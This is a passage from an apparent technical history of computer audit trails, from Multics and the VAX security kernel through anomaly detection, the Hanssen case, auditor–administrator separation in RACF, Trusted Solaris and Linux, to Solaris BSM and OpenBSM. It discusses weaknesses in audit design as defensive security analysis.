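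Two more flags cover possible covert channels, one for rates from 1 to 10 bits per second and the other for rates from 10 to 100. Three years later, the National Computer Security Center recommended a lower limit of 0.1 bits per second, a tenth of the rate where the lower flag starts.

The record format also addresses the problem of the shared payroll service, whose own account would appear in the record of every access. When a trusted Multics process acts for a user, the record can name both the process and the user. The process has to supply the user's name, however, so that name is only as reliable as the process.

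### Digital's VAX security kernel

Multics received a B2 rating. Digital Equipment Corporation aimed for A1 with a security kernel for its VAX computers. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* (Karger, Zurko and colleagues, 1990) describes this kernel, which is a virtual-machine monitor, a program that divides one computer into several simulated ones. Each virtual machine runs an ordinary operating system, either VMS or ULTRIX-32. The kernel runs at a hardware privilege level that no virtual machine can enter, so an intruder who takes over one of these operating systems should be unable to change the kernel or its audit mechanism.

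The kernel consists of layers, and no layer may call or depend on a higher one. Auditing has its own layer, above the scheduler and below the file system, which provides both the audit facilities and the security alarms. This layer contains 543 of the kernel's 48,785 executable statements, about one per cent, so there is relatively little code to examine, although the count excludes calls to the layer from elsewhere in the kernel. Karger and colleagues leave the details to a companion paper by Seiden and Melanson.

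Two privileges implement the guide's rule about the switch. A user needs `SET_AUDIT` to control the audit log and the alarms, and `DELETE_AUDIT` to delete audit data, so a site can give them to different people. Both can be used only through a trusted path, a direct connection between the user's terminal and the kernel that opens when the user presses the BREAK key. A program in a virtual machine cannot press the key, so it cannot turn off recording by itself.

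The trusted path also improves attribution. In most systems, a hidden malicious program can issue commands in its user's name, and the audit trail will attribute them to the user. On the VAX kernel, when a user types a security command in VMS, VMS prompts the user to press BREAK. The kernel then displays the action it is about to take and waits for approval, which gives the user a chance to notice if a malicious program has changed the command. Provided that the user read the screen, the audit log can then identify a person who saw and approved the action.

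Karger and colleagues preferred to remove covert channels where they could. Programs can signal through a shared pool of memory by using it up and releasing it, as in the full-disk example. The kernel avoids such pools and allocates its data structures at their maximum size when it starts. This prevents some signals that a B2 system might only record.

By 1990, about 40 engineers and managers were using the kernel on a typical day for their own development work, so the design was practical. But the National Computer Security Center was still analysing the kernel and had not confirmed that it met A1. Digital had not committed to selling it.

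The design that protected the trail also limited what it could contain. The kernel handled each virtual disk as a single object, and only the operating system inside the virtual machine could distinguish the files on it. The kernel could therefore record that a virtual machine had used a disk, but not which file someone had opened. It also could not tell apart the actions of people sharing a virtual machine. Karger and colleagues suggested giving each person a separate virtual machine or running an operating system rated at least C2 inside a shared one. In a shared machine, an investigator would have to rely on the C2 system's trail to find out who had opened the March payroll file.

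## Choosing what to record and reading it, from 1980 on

Digital's VAX kernel left it to a C2 system to record who had opened the March payroll file. On a busy system, that record would be one among millions. A site can record fewer events, or record everything and use software to search the trail, but somebody still has to look at the result in both cases.

### Comparing users with their own past

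James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) proposed software that would compare each user's activity with that user's own history. The firm's customer collected SMF records from its mainframes every day, used them for weekly or monthly accounting and audit reports, and kept several years of raw data on tape. Most of the audit reports went to data-processing staff and usually did not reach the people responsible for a database.

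Anderson's main complaint about audit trails was that they were "rarely complete and almost never geared to the needs of the security officers", not that they were long. Accountants had decided what systems collected, so some trails gave the number of records a job read from each file, while others gave only the total number of pages moved between storage and the processor.

Anderson ranked insiders by how hard they would be to find in an audit trail. A masquerader's use of someone else's account adds to the owner's normal work, so it should show up as unusual hours or volume. A legitimate user who misuses their own access is harder to find. Anderson accepted that statistical tests would not catch someone printing a few Snoopy calendars, though they should catch someone copying large amounts of data. The clandestine user, whom Anderson called "the little man who isn't there", is the hardest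 to find because this user takes control of the operating system and suppresses the records.

His prototype ran once a day and worked as follows:

1. It selects the records of the users under observation. Anderson expected a security office to follow 50 to 100 cases at a time, some of them chosen at random.
2. It sorts the records by user, job and time, and combines those from each job or session into one summary.
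3. It compares the summary with fixed limits, and with the mean and standard deviation of earlier sessions that used the same programs and files. It reports any value more than 2.58 standard deviations from the mean.
4. It adds the session to the history. If the history has no matching set of programs and files, it starts a new entry and reports that too.

For login times, James P. Anderson Co. illustrated a simpler measure. If A*ᵢ* is the user's normal number of logins in hour *i* and B*ᵢ* is the number on the day under examination, then

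score = Σ (A*ᵢ* − B*ᵢ*)², summed over the 24 hours.

Five sample users scored 0, 8, 107, 11 and 41, so a security officer might look into the third and fifth. But both may simply keep irregular hours. If a user normally logs in at any time of day or night, the measure cannot detect an impostor from the login time.

Anderson put values beyond 2.58 standard deviations in "the five percent range", but in a normal distribution only about 1 per cent of values lie that far out. If the shape of the distribution is unknown, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the share is at most 1/2.58², or about 15 per cent. With 2,000 innocent sessions a day, the security officer would get 20 false alarms for each quantity tested at a 1 per cent rate, and 300 at 15 per cent. If the software tests five independent quantities at 1 per cent each, it will flag about 98 sessions. Following only 100 sessions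 would reduce this to about five, but the officer would learn nothing about the other 1,900.

The prototype also added unusual sessions to the history it used for later comparisons. A user who copied slightly more data each week could therefore raise their own average and avoid an alarm. The software deleted any history entry that went 15 days without an update, so it checked the next session of that kind only against the fixed limits.

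Dorothy Denning's intrusion-detection model, published in 1987, generalized this approach so that it did not depend on SMF or any other particular source of records. In the model, software keeps statistical profiles of how users normally work with programs, files and other objects. As audit records arrive, it compares them with these profiles and generates an anomaly record when the activity differs too much. Rules then determine the response, such as alerting the security officer. This could reveal an intrusion while it was under way instead of after a daily run, but it still relied on unusual behaviour as a sign of misuse.

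The developers of such software assumed that a security officer would also inspect the logs carefully. But according to Wetmore's *Paradigms for the Reduction of Audit Trails* (1993), most administrators relied entirely on the software's conclusions. An intruder whose behaviour looked normal would then go undetected.

### Selecting before or after the event

The National Computer Security Center describes two ways to satisfy the Orange Book's requirement for selective audit. In pre-selection, the administrator chooses which events the system will record, as with the Multics audit flags. In post-selection, the system records every auditable event and the administrator later queries the records for the relevant ones. A system can offer either or both.

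Brown suggests a fast method of pre-selection. The TCB keeps a table in memory for each logged-in user, with two bits for each type of event, one for successes and one for failures. When an event occurs, the TCB checks the matching bit to decide whether to write a record. This check takes time even when no record is written, which reduces the time that pre-selection saves. Control Data's NOS operating system avoided the check by recording every security-related event.

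According to the National Computer Security Center, the advantage of pre-selection is better performance. The disadvantage is that nobody can reliably predict which events will matter later, and a site cannot determine what it has lost with the events it left out. With post-selection, the information is already in the trail when someone thinks of a new question, but writing and storing a potentially very large trail takes time and space.

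Users soon complain about a slow system and operators soon notice a full disk, but a missing record may not matter to anyone until an investigation years later. The everyday pressure is therefore to record less. The Center advises against turning recording off altogether and recommends that administrators not be able to exempt themselves from pre-selection.

### A server with 864 million records a day

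Suppose a server produces 10,000 audit records a second, each 500 bytes long. That is 5 megabytes a second, or 864 million records and 432 GB a day. A person reading one record a second for eight hours a day would read 28,800 of them, so the site would need 30,000 readers to keep up.

The table shows how much of the audit trail would remain under different kinds of selection. The assumptions are that the server has 2,000 equally active users, that successful access to shared program files accounts for 60 per cent of records, and that refused requests account for 2 per cent. These shares are invented, but Brown also expects successful accesses to make up most of any trail.

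| Selection | Records kept | GB a day | What the trail would omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 432 | Nothing |
| By object: omit successful access to shared program files | 40% | 173 | Who ran or read those programs |
| By user: one day in 14, on average | 7% | 31 | Most of what each user does |
| By user: 50 chosen accounts | 2.5% | 11 | Everything done under the other 1,950 accounts |
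| By event class: refused requests only | 2% | 9 | Every action the system permitted |

Even the smallest of these trails contains about 17 million records a day. Pre-selection can solve a storage problem, but on a server this busy the trail is still too long for people to read in full.

The one-day-in-14 row comes from Brown's proposal for spot checks. The administrator divides the users into ten groups and records everything each group does on one randomly chosen day in every two-week period. A single act of misuse then has a 1 in 14 chance of appearing in the trail. If someone misuses the system once in every two-week period for a year, the chance that at least one act appears is 1 − (13/14)²⁶, or about 85 per cent. Spot checks are therefore much better at catching habitual misuse than a single act, as long as users cannot tell when the system is recording them. Brown warns that a user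 might be able to tell by measuring how long an operation takes.

Selection by object can also add records. For a critical file, such as payroll data or the audit trail itself, Brown recommends an option to record every access regardless of other settings. If the file system has nested directories, the rule should cover a whole branch so that it applies automatically to new files.

### Condensing the trail

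A site can also record everything and then make the trail smaller. Compression keeps all the data but encodes it more compactly. The National Computer Security Center notes that this saves storage and writing time but takes processing time to encode and decode the records. Log reduction discards information that someone has judged unnecessary.

One method of reduction merges repeated events. If a backup program reads a file in 4,000 pieces and the system records every read, software can replace the 4,000 records with one that gives the first and last times, the number of reads and the total data read. But this can hide the order of events. Suppose a program reads a settings file at 09:00, 09:02 and 09:10. The clerk rlee changes the file at 09:05, and the program sends a message at 09:06. The original records show that the program had not yet read her change when it sent the message, but a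 merged record of three reads between 09:00 and 09:10 does not.

Safer software would merge only the first two reads, because nothing relevant happened between them. Merging three or more such reads would still lose the intervals between them, which can help an investigator distinguish a person from an automated program. Merging is especially risky for covert channels. In the full-disk example, the Unclassified program receives the message as a sequence of successful and failed attempts to create a file. If software replaces that sequence with two totals, the audit record no longer contains the message.

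Another method drops records of objects that nothing else depends on. For example, a compiler may create a temporary file, read it back and delete it before any other program opens it. The deleted file can no longer affect anything, so its records seem useless for explaining the later state of the system. Until the file is deleted, however, another program could still open it, so the software must keep the records until then. The method therefore saves long-term storage but does not reduce the work of recording.

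An intruder can use a temporary file in the same way. Suppose a malicious program copies payroll data into a temporary file, sends the contents over the network and deletes the file. The reduced trail may still show that the program opened the payroll file and a network connection, but it will no longer show the temporary file's name or creation time, which might have identified the program or linked it to another attack. The method also assumes that the trail records every way one program can affect another. If two programs communicate through an unrecorded channel, the software may wrongly conclude that nothing depended on the file.

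A site can avoid most of these losses by searching a reduced copy and keeping the original for as long as an investigation might need it. The site then loses most of the storage savings, but searches are still faster.

### Weekly review

The National Computer Security Center recommends a weekly review, which was already compulsory for some systems. According to Brown, the Defense Department's Industrial Security Manual required the system security supervisor to review audit trails at least weekly and to keep them for one inspection cycle. On the example server, a week's trail would hold about six billion records, so the supervisor could review it only through queries and summaries.

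The Center expected this work to rely on a batch program that combined a query language with a report generator. Brown's example is a query for all failed file accesses by three named users between 06:00 and 12:00. This helps a reviewer who already suspects those users. To find an unknown offender, the reviewer has to think of a query that would match the offender's behaviour.

### Robert Hanssen's searches

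Robert Hanssen was an FBI agent who spied for the Soviet Union and later Russia. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), he spied, with interruptions, from November 1979 until his arrest in February 2001, two months before his mandatory retirement. In his last period of espionage, he took material almost exclusively from the Automated Case Support system (ACS), which the FBI had introduced in 1995 to hold its investigative files.

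The Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs' *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002) describes how he also used ACS to find out whether the FBI suspected him. He searched for several spellings of his name, his home address, the code names of espionage investigations, and the names of agents in espionage squads. He also looked for documents about "dead drops", hidden places where spies leave material for each other, and for signs that the FBI had assigned people to watch the places he used. These searches did not alert the FBI because "computer audit logs generally go unreviewed". The commission found that some FBI systems lacked the resources for the required audits, and that when audits took place, staff reviewed the logs sporadically or not at all.

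ACS had one way to alert somebody to a suspicious access. When an employee without access to certain restricted cases searched for one or tried to view it, the system sent a "silent hit" to the agent responsible for that case. But these alerts applied only to people without access, and Hanssen used only his ordinary rights. The FBI had restricted about 500 of the documents he opened too loosely, and much of the rest was generally available.

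A trail of refused requests, the RACF default, would therefore have missed most of what Hanssen did. Anderson's statistical tests might not have helped much either. Hanssen was a legitimate user in Anderson's sense, and a supervisor whose work ranges over many cases may open new combinations of files every week. The clearest evidence was his search terms. An operating-system record of reads from the ACS database would not contain them, so a reviewer would need the application's own records.

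The Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs concluded that an auditing programme "would surely have flagged" Hanssen's frequent checks on whether he was under investigation. That conclusion is probably too confident, because the commission already knew whom to look for. Some of his searches could have been innocent, since agents' names appear in their own case reports and agents who investigate spies have good reason to search for "espionage". His searches for his home address and his dead drops are harder to explain, especially together. A simple query for employees who searched for their own address would have needed no statistical profile and would probably have returned few enough names for someone to check. Nobody can tell from Hanssen's searches alone how many innocent employees it would have included.

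### The value of reading a trail late

A site might reply that an audit trail is worth keeping even if people read it only after an incident, and the Hanssen case partly supports this. After the case came to light, FBI staff used the logs to identify thousands of files that he had downloaded or displayed long enough to read or print. Without the logs, the FBI would have had little basis for distinguishing the files he had seen from the others he could have opened. The National Computer Security Center also lists damage assessment as a purpose of audit.

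The logs could not show which of those files he had passed on. *Testimony of Kenneth H. Senser, Assistant Director, Security* describes about 26 diskettes that held some 6,000 pages, much of it from ACS. Several FBI sources had lost their lives or their freedom because of Hanssen's use of the system, and he had compromised more than 50 sources and potential recruits. Because the FBI read the audit trail late, it could use the trail to help understand this damage but not to prevent it.

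The reply is therefore a good argument for recording successful accesses and keeping the records for years, but not for leaving them unread, because a few narrow queries each week add little to the cost of recording and storing them. Someone must still follow up the results, and the FBI lacked the people and time to do that.

After Hanssen's arrest, the FBI introduced what Senser called "Enhanced Computer Audit Procedures". According to Deseret News' *FBI faulted for not detecting spy earlier*, the Inspector General credited the FBI with reforms in a 2003 review but warned that agents still had no immediate way to know whether someone had read their sensitive files.

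## Separating the auditor from the administrator, from 1985 on

Hanssen had only an ordinary user's rights, and investigators could still read the logs of his searches. An administrator may be able to turn off recording temporarily, edit the stored trail, or use control over passwords to log in as someone else. The National Computer Security Center called administrators an unavoidable risk in auditing. It recommended checking their backgrounds before appointing them and watching for unexplained changes in how they worked.

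### A single, unaccountable individual

The Center also recommended that different people serve as administrator and auditor. The auditor chooses which events to record, sets the audit flags and analyses the trail. The Center quoted a 1985 paper by Virgil Gligor of the University of Maryland, who argued that if one person did both jobs, the entire security function would belong to "a single, unaccountable individual". *A Guide to Understanding Trusted Facility Management* (Gligor, 1989) gives the example of a security administrator who misuses his authority and then uses the auditor's functions to erase the evidence. Access controls do little to prevent this because the administrator sets them. The audit trail is therefore the main check on an administrator, and it works only if the administrator does not control it.

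Another of the Center's proposals divides the auditor's own authority. One person may switch recording off, and only another may switch it back on. The first person can still misuse the system while recording is off, but the second must then restore it and has reason to ask why it stopped. This makes misuse easier to notice but does not prevent it, and somebody still has to notice that recording has stopped. It is also inconvenient when recording stops for an innocent reason at night and the only person on duty cannot restart it.

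### Roles from class C2 to A1

The Orange Book's requirements for separate roles grew stricter in the higher classes, as the Center and Gligor describe.

| Class | Separation the system must support | Who may do the auditing |
|---|---|---|
| C2 and B1 | None | Anyone the site appoints, including an operator who does every other administrative job |
| B2 | Operator functions separate from administrator functions | An administrator, who may also manage security settings and maintain the TCB |
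| B3 and A1 | Security functions also separate from other administrative functions, with a distinct, auditable action to enter the security administrator's role | Still possibly the security administrator |

At B2, an administrator can always log in as an operator, but an operator cannot obtain the administrator's functions. Gligor says this separation is mainly meant to limit the damage from untrusted or faulty code running with administrative privileges, so it is not chiefly a defence against dishonest staff. At B3, the audit trail can also show when someone took up the security administrator's powers, and the role may include non-security functions only if its security work requires them.

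No class required a separate auditor. Gligor thought the omission obviously undesirable, but his guide could only recommend practices, not add to the criteria. A manufacturer could therefore supply an A1 system, with the strongest evidence that its audit mechanism worked, to a site where the same people controlled both the mechanism and the security settings.

Gligor recommended dividing the work among six roles: system programmer, security administrator, auditor, account administrator, and two kinds of operator. He wanted the auditor strictly separate from the other roles below system programmer, because the audit trail records what all users do, including administrators. The system would record the auditor's commands too. He also warned against giving everyone in a role the same password, because any of them could then act as another. On systems with labels, he suggested storing the trail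 at a level above all other data, so that only the auditor would have clearance to read it.

### RACF: SPECIAL, AUDITOR and ROAUDIT

IBM had divided the two jobs before Gligor's paper appeared. IBM's 1984 auditor's guide was addressed to people with the AUDITOR attribute, a setting in a user's RACF definition. According to IBM's *z/OS Security Server RACF Security Administrator's Guide*, the security administrator normally has a different attribute, SPECIAL, which gives full control over every profile in the RACF database. SPECIAL does not include the functions reserved for auditors. IBM's *The RACF auditor* compares the auditor to a financial auditor in a bank. The administrator establishes the controls, and the auditor tests whether they are adequate and effective.

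The auditor also controls SAUDIT, the setting that logs what SPECIAL users do. It is on when RACF first starts, according to IBM's *Setting and listing audit controls*. STIG Viewer's *IBM z/OS RACF Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2020) directs reviewers of US defence systems to confirm that it is still on. A similar setting covers users with the OPERATIONS attribute, which can give access to resources that their profiles would otherwise deny. It is off at first, so an auditor who keeps the defaults may miss what some very powerful users do.

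The division has a weakness at its base. As the threat description *T 5.122 Misuse of RACF attributes in z/OS* points out, a SPECIAL user can assign the other attributes, including AUDITOR, to any user ID. Suppose an administrator with the account name kmoss wants to copy the March payroll data set without leaving a record:

1. He gives the AUDITOR attribute to a second account that he controls. RACF logs this command, because SAUDIT is on.
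2. He logs in with the second account and turns off SAUDIT and any other setting that would log his commands.
3. Under his first account, he gives himself permission to read the data set, copies it and withdraws the permission.
4. He returns to the second account and restores the settings.

The record of the first command remains in the trail, and a reviewer who checks for new holders of AUDITOR would find it. RACF thus makes it hard for an administrator to misuse the system without leaving a trace, but it does not stop the misuse. System programmers can prevent even this trace by making SMF discard type 80 records. Some accesses also go unlogged whatever the auditor's settings, because a program that calls RACF can specify that the check not be logged.

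US defence rules for RACF's AUDITOR attribute are looser than IBM's advice. IBM tells sites not to give AUDITOR to users who have SPECIAL. STIG Viewer's *IBM z/OS RACF Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2021) accepts a system if only "auditing and/or security personnel" have AUDITOR, and calls for documents justifying each case. Under that wording, a security administrator with both attributes could pass the check.

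A third attribute, ROAUDIT, is for auditors who only need to view information. IBM's *The ROAUDIT attribute* explains that its holder can list the information available to administrators and auditors, but cannot choose what RACF logs, change the RACF database or gain additional access to protected data. A site can give it to an outside reviewer without letting that person turn off logging.

### Trusted Solaris: storage and selection

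Trusted Solaris was a version of Sun Microsystems' Solaris with mandatory labels. *Trusted Solaris Audit Administration* describes how the 2001 release divided audit work. The system administrator set up and maintained the file systems that held the audit trail, while the security administrator decided what to record and analysed the results. A British evaluation had given an earlier release, 2.5.1, a functionality rating modelled on class B1. That class required no separation of roles, so Sun had gone further than it required.

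Users assumed these roles to do administrative work, and labels limited what they could do in each role. For example, Oracle's *Preventing Audit Trail Overflow* tells the security administrator to change the audit policy in the role `secadmin` at the label `admin_low`, the lowest on the system. Since a program cannot normally write to a file with a lower label than its own, malicious code running at an ordinary user's label could not alter settings stored at `admin_low`.

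The division protected the audit trail from some kinds of misuse by a single person. A system administrator might fill the audit file systems, but by default the system then suspended every auditable action. Only the security administrator could choose a policy that let work continue while the system discarded records, and doing so took the machine outside its evaluated configuration.

Each administrator could still do harm alone. The system administrator could presumably delete trail files while maintaining their storage, although the security administrator might notice the gap. The security administrator could exclude a type of event from auditing, carry out an action of that type, and then review the trail. Gligor would have given the review to someone else. Trusted Solaris also kept root, the traditional all-powerful Unix account, as a role, so a site still had to decide whom to trust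 with it.

### Linux: capabilities, login identity and locked rules

Linux divides root's power into smaller privileges called capabilities, three of which concern audit. According to *capabilities(7)*, a page of the Linux manual, `CAP_AUDIT_CONTROL` lets a program switch auditing on or off and change its rules, `CAP_AUDIT_READ` lets it read records as the kernel sends them out, and `CAP_AUDIT_WRITE` lets it add its own records to the trail. A site can therefore run a monitoring program that reads audit records but cannot switch auditing off. Capabilities belong to running programs rather than people, however, so the site has to build an auditor's role from them. Programs that root starts usually have all three capabilities, so they can change the rules and add misleading messages to the trail.

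Linux also keeps a login identity, called `auid`, which normally stays the same when a person changes to another account. If kmoss logs in under his own name and then becomes root, the kernel treats his programs as root's when it checks permissions, but the audit record still contains kmoss as the login identity. *auditctl(8)*, the manual page for the command that controls auditing, shows how to use the difference:

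`auditctl -a always,exit -F dir=/home/ -F uid=0 -C auid!=obj_uid`

The rule applies to everything under `/home/`, where Linux usually keeps users' personal files. The number 0 is root's user ID, and `obj_uid` is the owner of the file. The kernel writes a record when a program running as root accesses a file that does not belong to the person who logged in. But if several administrators log in directly as root with a shared password, they all have the same login identity, so the record does not show which of them was responsible.

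A program needs `CAP_AUDIT_CONTROL` to change a login identity that is already set, so root can normally change it but an ordinary user cannot. The option `--loginuid-immutable` prevents root from changing it too, but causes problems in some containers (isolated environments that share one kernel).

The audit rules can have similar protection. After the command `auditctl -e 2`, the kernel refuses and records every attempt to change the audit configuration until the machine restarts. STIG View's *The TOSS audit system must protect auditing rules from unauthorized change* explains that an intruder therefore cannot change the rules, act unrecorded and restore them without a restart, which an administrator would notice and could investigate. This resembles the 1987 proposal to give two people separate authority over the switch, with a restart in place of the second person. It is weaker because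 one person with root access can both remove the locking command from the start-up rules and restart the machine. On a server that often restarts for software updates, one more restart may go unnoticed.

The lock also preserves whatever rules are in place, including bad ones. Ubuntu's copy of the manual includes a sample rule that excludes all records from `sudo`, the program administrators use to run commands as root. If an administrator adds that rule and then locks the configuration, nobody can remove it without a restart. The lock does not protect the audit daemon either, because any sufficiently privileged user can stop the daemon with an option of the same `auditctl` command.

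Locked audit rules can still disappear. Red Hat's *Why are audit watch rules removed when the immutable flag is set?* describes a case in which the kernel removed two rules that watched a service script, despite the lock. The kernel logged both removals with the login identity 4294967295, which means that none was set. That suggests a background process rather than a logged-in administrator, but the log lines alone do not establish the cause. A site that depends on the lock should periodically compare the active rules with the intended ones.

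### Root and the system programmer

All these divisions depend on software that someone has to install and repair. On an ordinary Linux machine, root can rewrite the stored trail, replace the audit daemon with an altered copy, or install a different kernel. Giving the auditor a separate account does not help if root can reset its password or change the program that checks it. Likewise, taking `CAP_AUDIT_CONTROL` away from an administrator achieves little if the administrator can still change the kernel that enforces capabilities.

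The problem is older than Linux. In Gligor's scheme, the system programmer dominates every other role, including the auditor, because the system programmer loads and repairs the TCB. Some of this work cannot appear in the audit trail because it happens before the auditor's programs are loaded. Gligor suggested confining these powers to a maintenance mode and doing development on a separate machine. Where more protection was needed, a system programmer could log in only while another was also logged in. These measures rely on supervision instead of a technical barrier, so they fail if the two programmers collude or one of them does not watch.

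### Sending records to another administrator's machine

A site can avoid much of this difficulty by putting the trail where the administrator has no authority. The National Computer Security Center suggested sending it to a dedicated processor, which would also make it easier to analyse. This separates the duties only if someone other than the administrator runs that machine. If kmoss is root on the payroll server but has no account on the log server, he can delete the local trail but not the copies already sent, unless a log-server administrator helps him or he exploits a flaw in that server.

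This protects only records that have already reached the log server. Once kmoss controls the payroll server, he can stop sending records, send false ones, or tamper with those still waiting in its buffers. The log server's administrators can detect that records have stopped completely if they expect regular traffic, but a few missing or invented records may look normal. Cryptography and special hardware can limit these attacks, but the log server can still store only what the sending machine produced.

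Forwarding also fails if the same password or central account system gives kmoss root access to both machines, because he can then remove both copies. The log server becomes a valuable target too. If it holds the trails of 50 machines, it needs as much protection as the most sensitive data on any of them.

### When one person does both jobs

Gligor's six roles do not require six people, since he left each site to decide who should fill them. Separating audit takes at least two people, one to audit and one to do everything else. His rule about system programmers raises this to three, and the site needs more to cover holidays and illness. A company with a single administrator cannot separate the roles, and the Orange Book did not require it to at C2 or B1.

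Separation also has drawbacks beyond the need for more staff. According to Tenable's *4.1.3.41 Ensure the audit configuration is immutable*, a site that locks its Linux audit rules must restart the machine whenever it changes them. An auditor needs enough technical knowledge to understand the audit trail, and the person best able to explain it may be the one under review. In Oracle's manual, the security administrator writes shell scripts (small command programs) "with the help of the system administrator".

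Separate accounts for ordinary and administrative work still help a lone administrator by limiting what a mistake or a malicious program can do, which was the main purpose of the separation at B2. They provide no check on the administrator, however, so the company needs somebody else to see the records. Forwarding them to an outside firm is probably the most useful step, because it needs no second administrator on the staff. The firm must control its own storage, and someone other than the administrator must receive its reports. The recipient can be a manager who cannot read an audit trail, since a manager can still ask why recording stopped.

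## Solaris BSM, OpenBSM and Apple's Endpoint Security

Ordinary Solaris had an audit subsystem, the Basic Security Module (BSM), similar to the one in the specialist product Trusted Solaris. According to Sun Microsystems' *SunSHIELD Basic Security Module Guide* (1995), BSM supplied the two C2 features that Solaris otherwise lacked: an audit trail, and control over shared devices such as tape drives. Sun included it from Solaris 2.3 onwards, but it stayed off until an administrator ran a script and restarted the machine. Oracle later changed this, so Solaris 11 records logins, password changes and a few similar events by default.

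Apple put an open-source version of BSM into macOS. Since 2020, Apple has been replacing BSM with Endpoint Security, which sends events to security products that determine which events are kept.

### An audit identity set at login

When the clerk rlee logs in, Solaris gives her first process an audit ID, and every process she starts during the session inherits it. Like the `auid` on Linux, this ID stays the same if she switches to root. Solaris also sets a session ID and a terminal ID, which identifies the machine and device she logged in from.

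BSM repeats these identifiers in almost every record, along with the full path of any file involved. An investigator can therefore understand a record without first finding the login that preceded it. Message queues and shared memory are an exception, because BSM identifies them by numbers that are valid only while the object exists. Sun Microsystems did not expect this to cause trouble, since programs seldom used these objects.

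### Event classes and the two masks

Each auditable event has a number and belongs to one or more classes. Kernel events have numbers up to 2047, and higher numbers are for user-space programs, such as the login program, that submit their own records. Administrators choose what to audit by class, so they don't have to list hundreds of events. The 1995 version defined 18 classes, including `fr` for reading files, `fw` for writing them, `lo` for logins and logouts, `ad` for administrative actions, and `all`. A site could define more classes or move events between classes.

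Every process has two masks, one for successful events and one for failed events, with one bit for each class. In the configuration files, `fr` selects both outcomes, `+fr` only successes and `-fr` only failures. A caret cancels an earlier selection, so `-all,^-fc` means all failures except failures to create a file. At login, Solaris calculates the masks as follows:

user's masks = (machine-wide flags + always-audit flags) − never-audit flags

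The machine-wide flags come from the `audit_control` file, and the other two sets come from the user's entry in `audit_user`. Because the subtraction comes last, a never-audit flag overrides the machine-wide rules. Sun Microsystems warns about this using the example of a user called fred, for whom a site wants to record everything except successful reads. The entry `fred:all:+fr` would also cancel any machine-wide instruction to record successful reads. The correct entry, `fred:all,^+fr:`, leaves that instruction in force.

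A never-audit flag can also exempt a user from auditing completely. By default, as on Trusted Solaris, the system suspended auditable work when its audit disks filled up. Sun therefore suggested creating an account with root's user ID and the entry `audit:no:all`, which an administrator could use to free some space. Anyone who learned that account's password could act as root without leaving an audit record.

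If an administrator adds flags to rlee's entry in `audit_user` while she is logged in, her current session keeps its old masks. To apply the new flags immediately, the administrator must also change the masks of her running processes with `auditconfig`.

### A record of rlee opening the payroll file

Each BSM record is a sequence of tokens. The first byte of a token gives its type, which determines the order and size of the fields that follow. The table shows the record BSM would write if rlee successfully opened the March payroll file for reading. The values are invented and appear in the text format of `praudit`, Sun's display program. The sizes follow from the field layouts in the 1995 guide.

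| Token | Text from `praudit` | Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header | `header,110,1,AUE_OPEN_R,,Mon Mar 4 09:14:00 1996, + 270 msec` | 18 | Length of the whole record, format version, event and time |
| Path | `path,/export/payroll/march` | 24 | Full path of the file |
| Attribute | `attribute,100640,payadmin,payroll,1805,13871,0` | 25 | File type and permissions, owner, group, and numbers that identify the file on disk |
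| Subject | `subject,rlee,rlee,payroll,rlee,payroll,424,223,0 0 ws12` | 37 | Audit ID, effective user and group, real user and group, process, session and terminal |
| Return | `return,success,3` | 6 | Outcome, and the handle that the kernel gave the program |

The trail itself is binary. This record would begin with the hexadecimal bytes 14 00 00 00 6E 01 00 48. The first byte identifies a header token, the next four give the record's length of 110 bytes, 01 is the version, and 00 48 is event 72, opening a file for reading.

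The attribute token shows why the kernel allowed the request. The permissions 640 let members of the file's group read it, and the subject token shows that rlee's program was running with the group `payroll`. If she had become root first, the subject token would begin `subject,rlee,root`.

A site can add a sequence-number token, which helps reveal lost records, and a trailer token, which repeats the record's length so that software can read the trail backwards.

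### How the mask selected the record

In Sun's example, the machine-wide setting is `lo,ad,-all,^-fc`, which selects all logins and administrative actions, and every failed event except a failure to create a file. If the administrator gives rlee the entry `rlee:+fr:`, her success mask contains `lo`, `ad` and `fr`, and her failure mask contains everything except `fc`.

When the system call finishes, the kernel chooses the mask that matches the outcome and writes a record if

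event's classes AND mask ≠ 0,

where AND keeps only the bits that are on in both numbers. Event 72 belongs only to `fr`, whose value is 1. The open succeeded and the `fr` bit is on in rlee's success mask, so the result is 1 and the kernel writes the record. Without her entry in `audit_user`, the result would be 0 and the access would leave no trace. If the file's permissions had stopped her, the failure mask would have selected the event even without that entry.

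Small differences in a request can therefore determine whether it appears in the trail. Suppose rlee also has permission to change a file of overtime claims. If she opens it for both reading and writing, that is event 80, with the value 3 for `fr` and `fw` together, so her success mask selects it. If she opens it only for writing, that is event 76, with the value 2, which her success mask does not select, so she could overwrite the claims without leaving a record. She has only read permission for the payroll file, so an attempt to open it for writing would fail, and her failure mask would select the event.

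BSM also has no event for individual reads of an open file. Mapping a file into memory is another way to read it, but that event belongs by default to the class `no`, which BSM ignores even when a site selects `all`. Audit records do not include the event's class, so an investigator needs the class definitions and masks that applied at the time to work out whether an event should have left a record.

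Sites had a strong reason to limit which events they audited. Sun Microsystems considered storage the largest cost of auditing, and warned that compiling a five-file program in under a minute could generate thousands of records. Its estimates for file reads are hard to reconcile. In one, excluding successful reads by the user fred removes about a quarter of his audit data. In another, excluding the file-read class `fr` removes more than two-thirds of all audit data. The two figures may come from different workloads, so a site would have had to measure its own.

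### From Solaris to macOS and FreeBSD

Apple needed an audit subsystem to get a security certificate under the Common Criteria, the international scheme that succeeded the Orange Book. It wanted to be evaluated against the Controlled Access Protection Profile (CAPP), whose requirements include comprehensive logging of security events (Salamon and Watson, 2005). Apple hired McAfee Research to write the software, according to the TrustedBSD Project's *Initial vendor import of the TrustedBSD OpenBSM distribution* (2006). That software became OpenBSM, an open-source implementation of Sun's file format and programming interface, with its own versions of `praudit` and of `auditreduce`, which selects and merges records.

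ilostmynotes' *openbsm auditd on os x these are logs* (2013) gives the reasons for using Sun's format: it was already the usual format on Unix, it had thorough documentation, an earlier evaluated system had used it, and developers could extend it. Tokens made extension fairly easy. FreeBSD, for example, can include the labels used for mandatory access control in its records.

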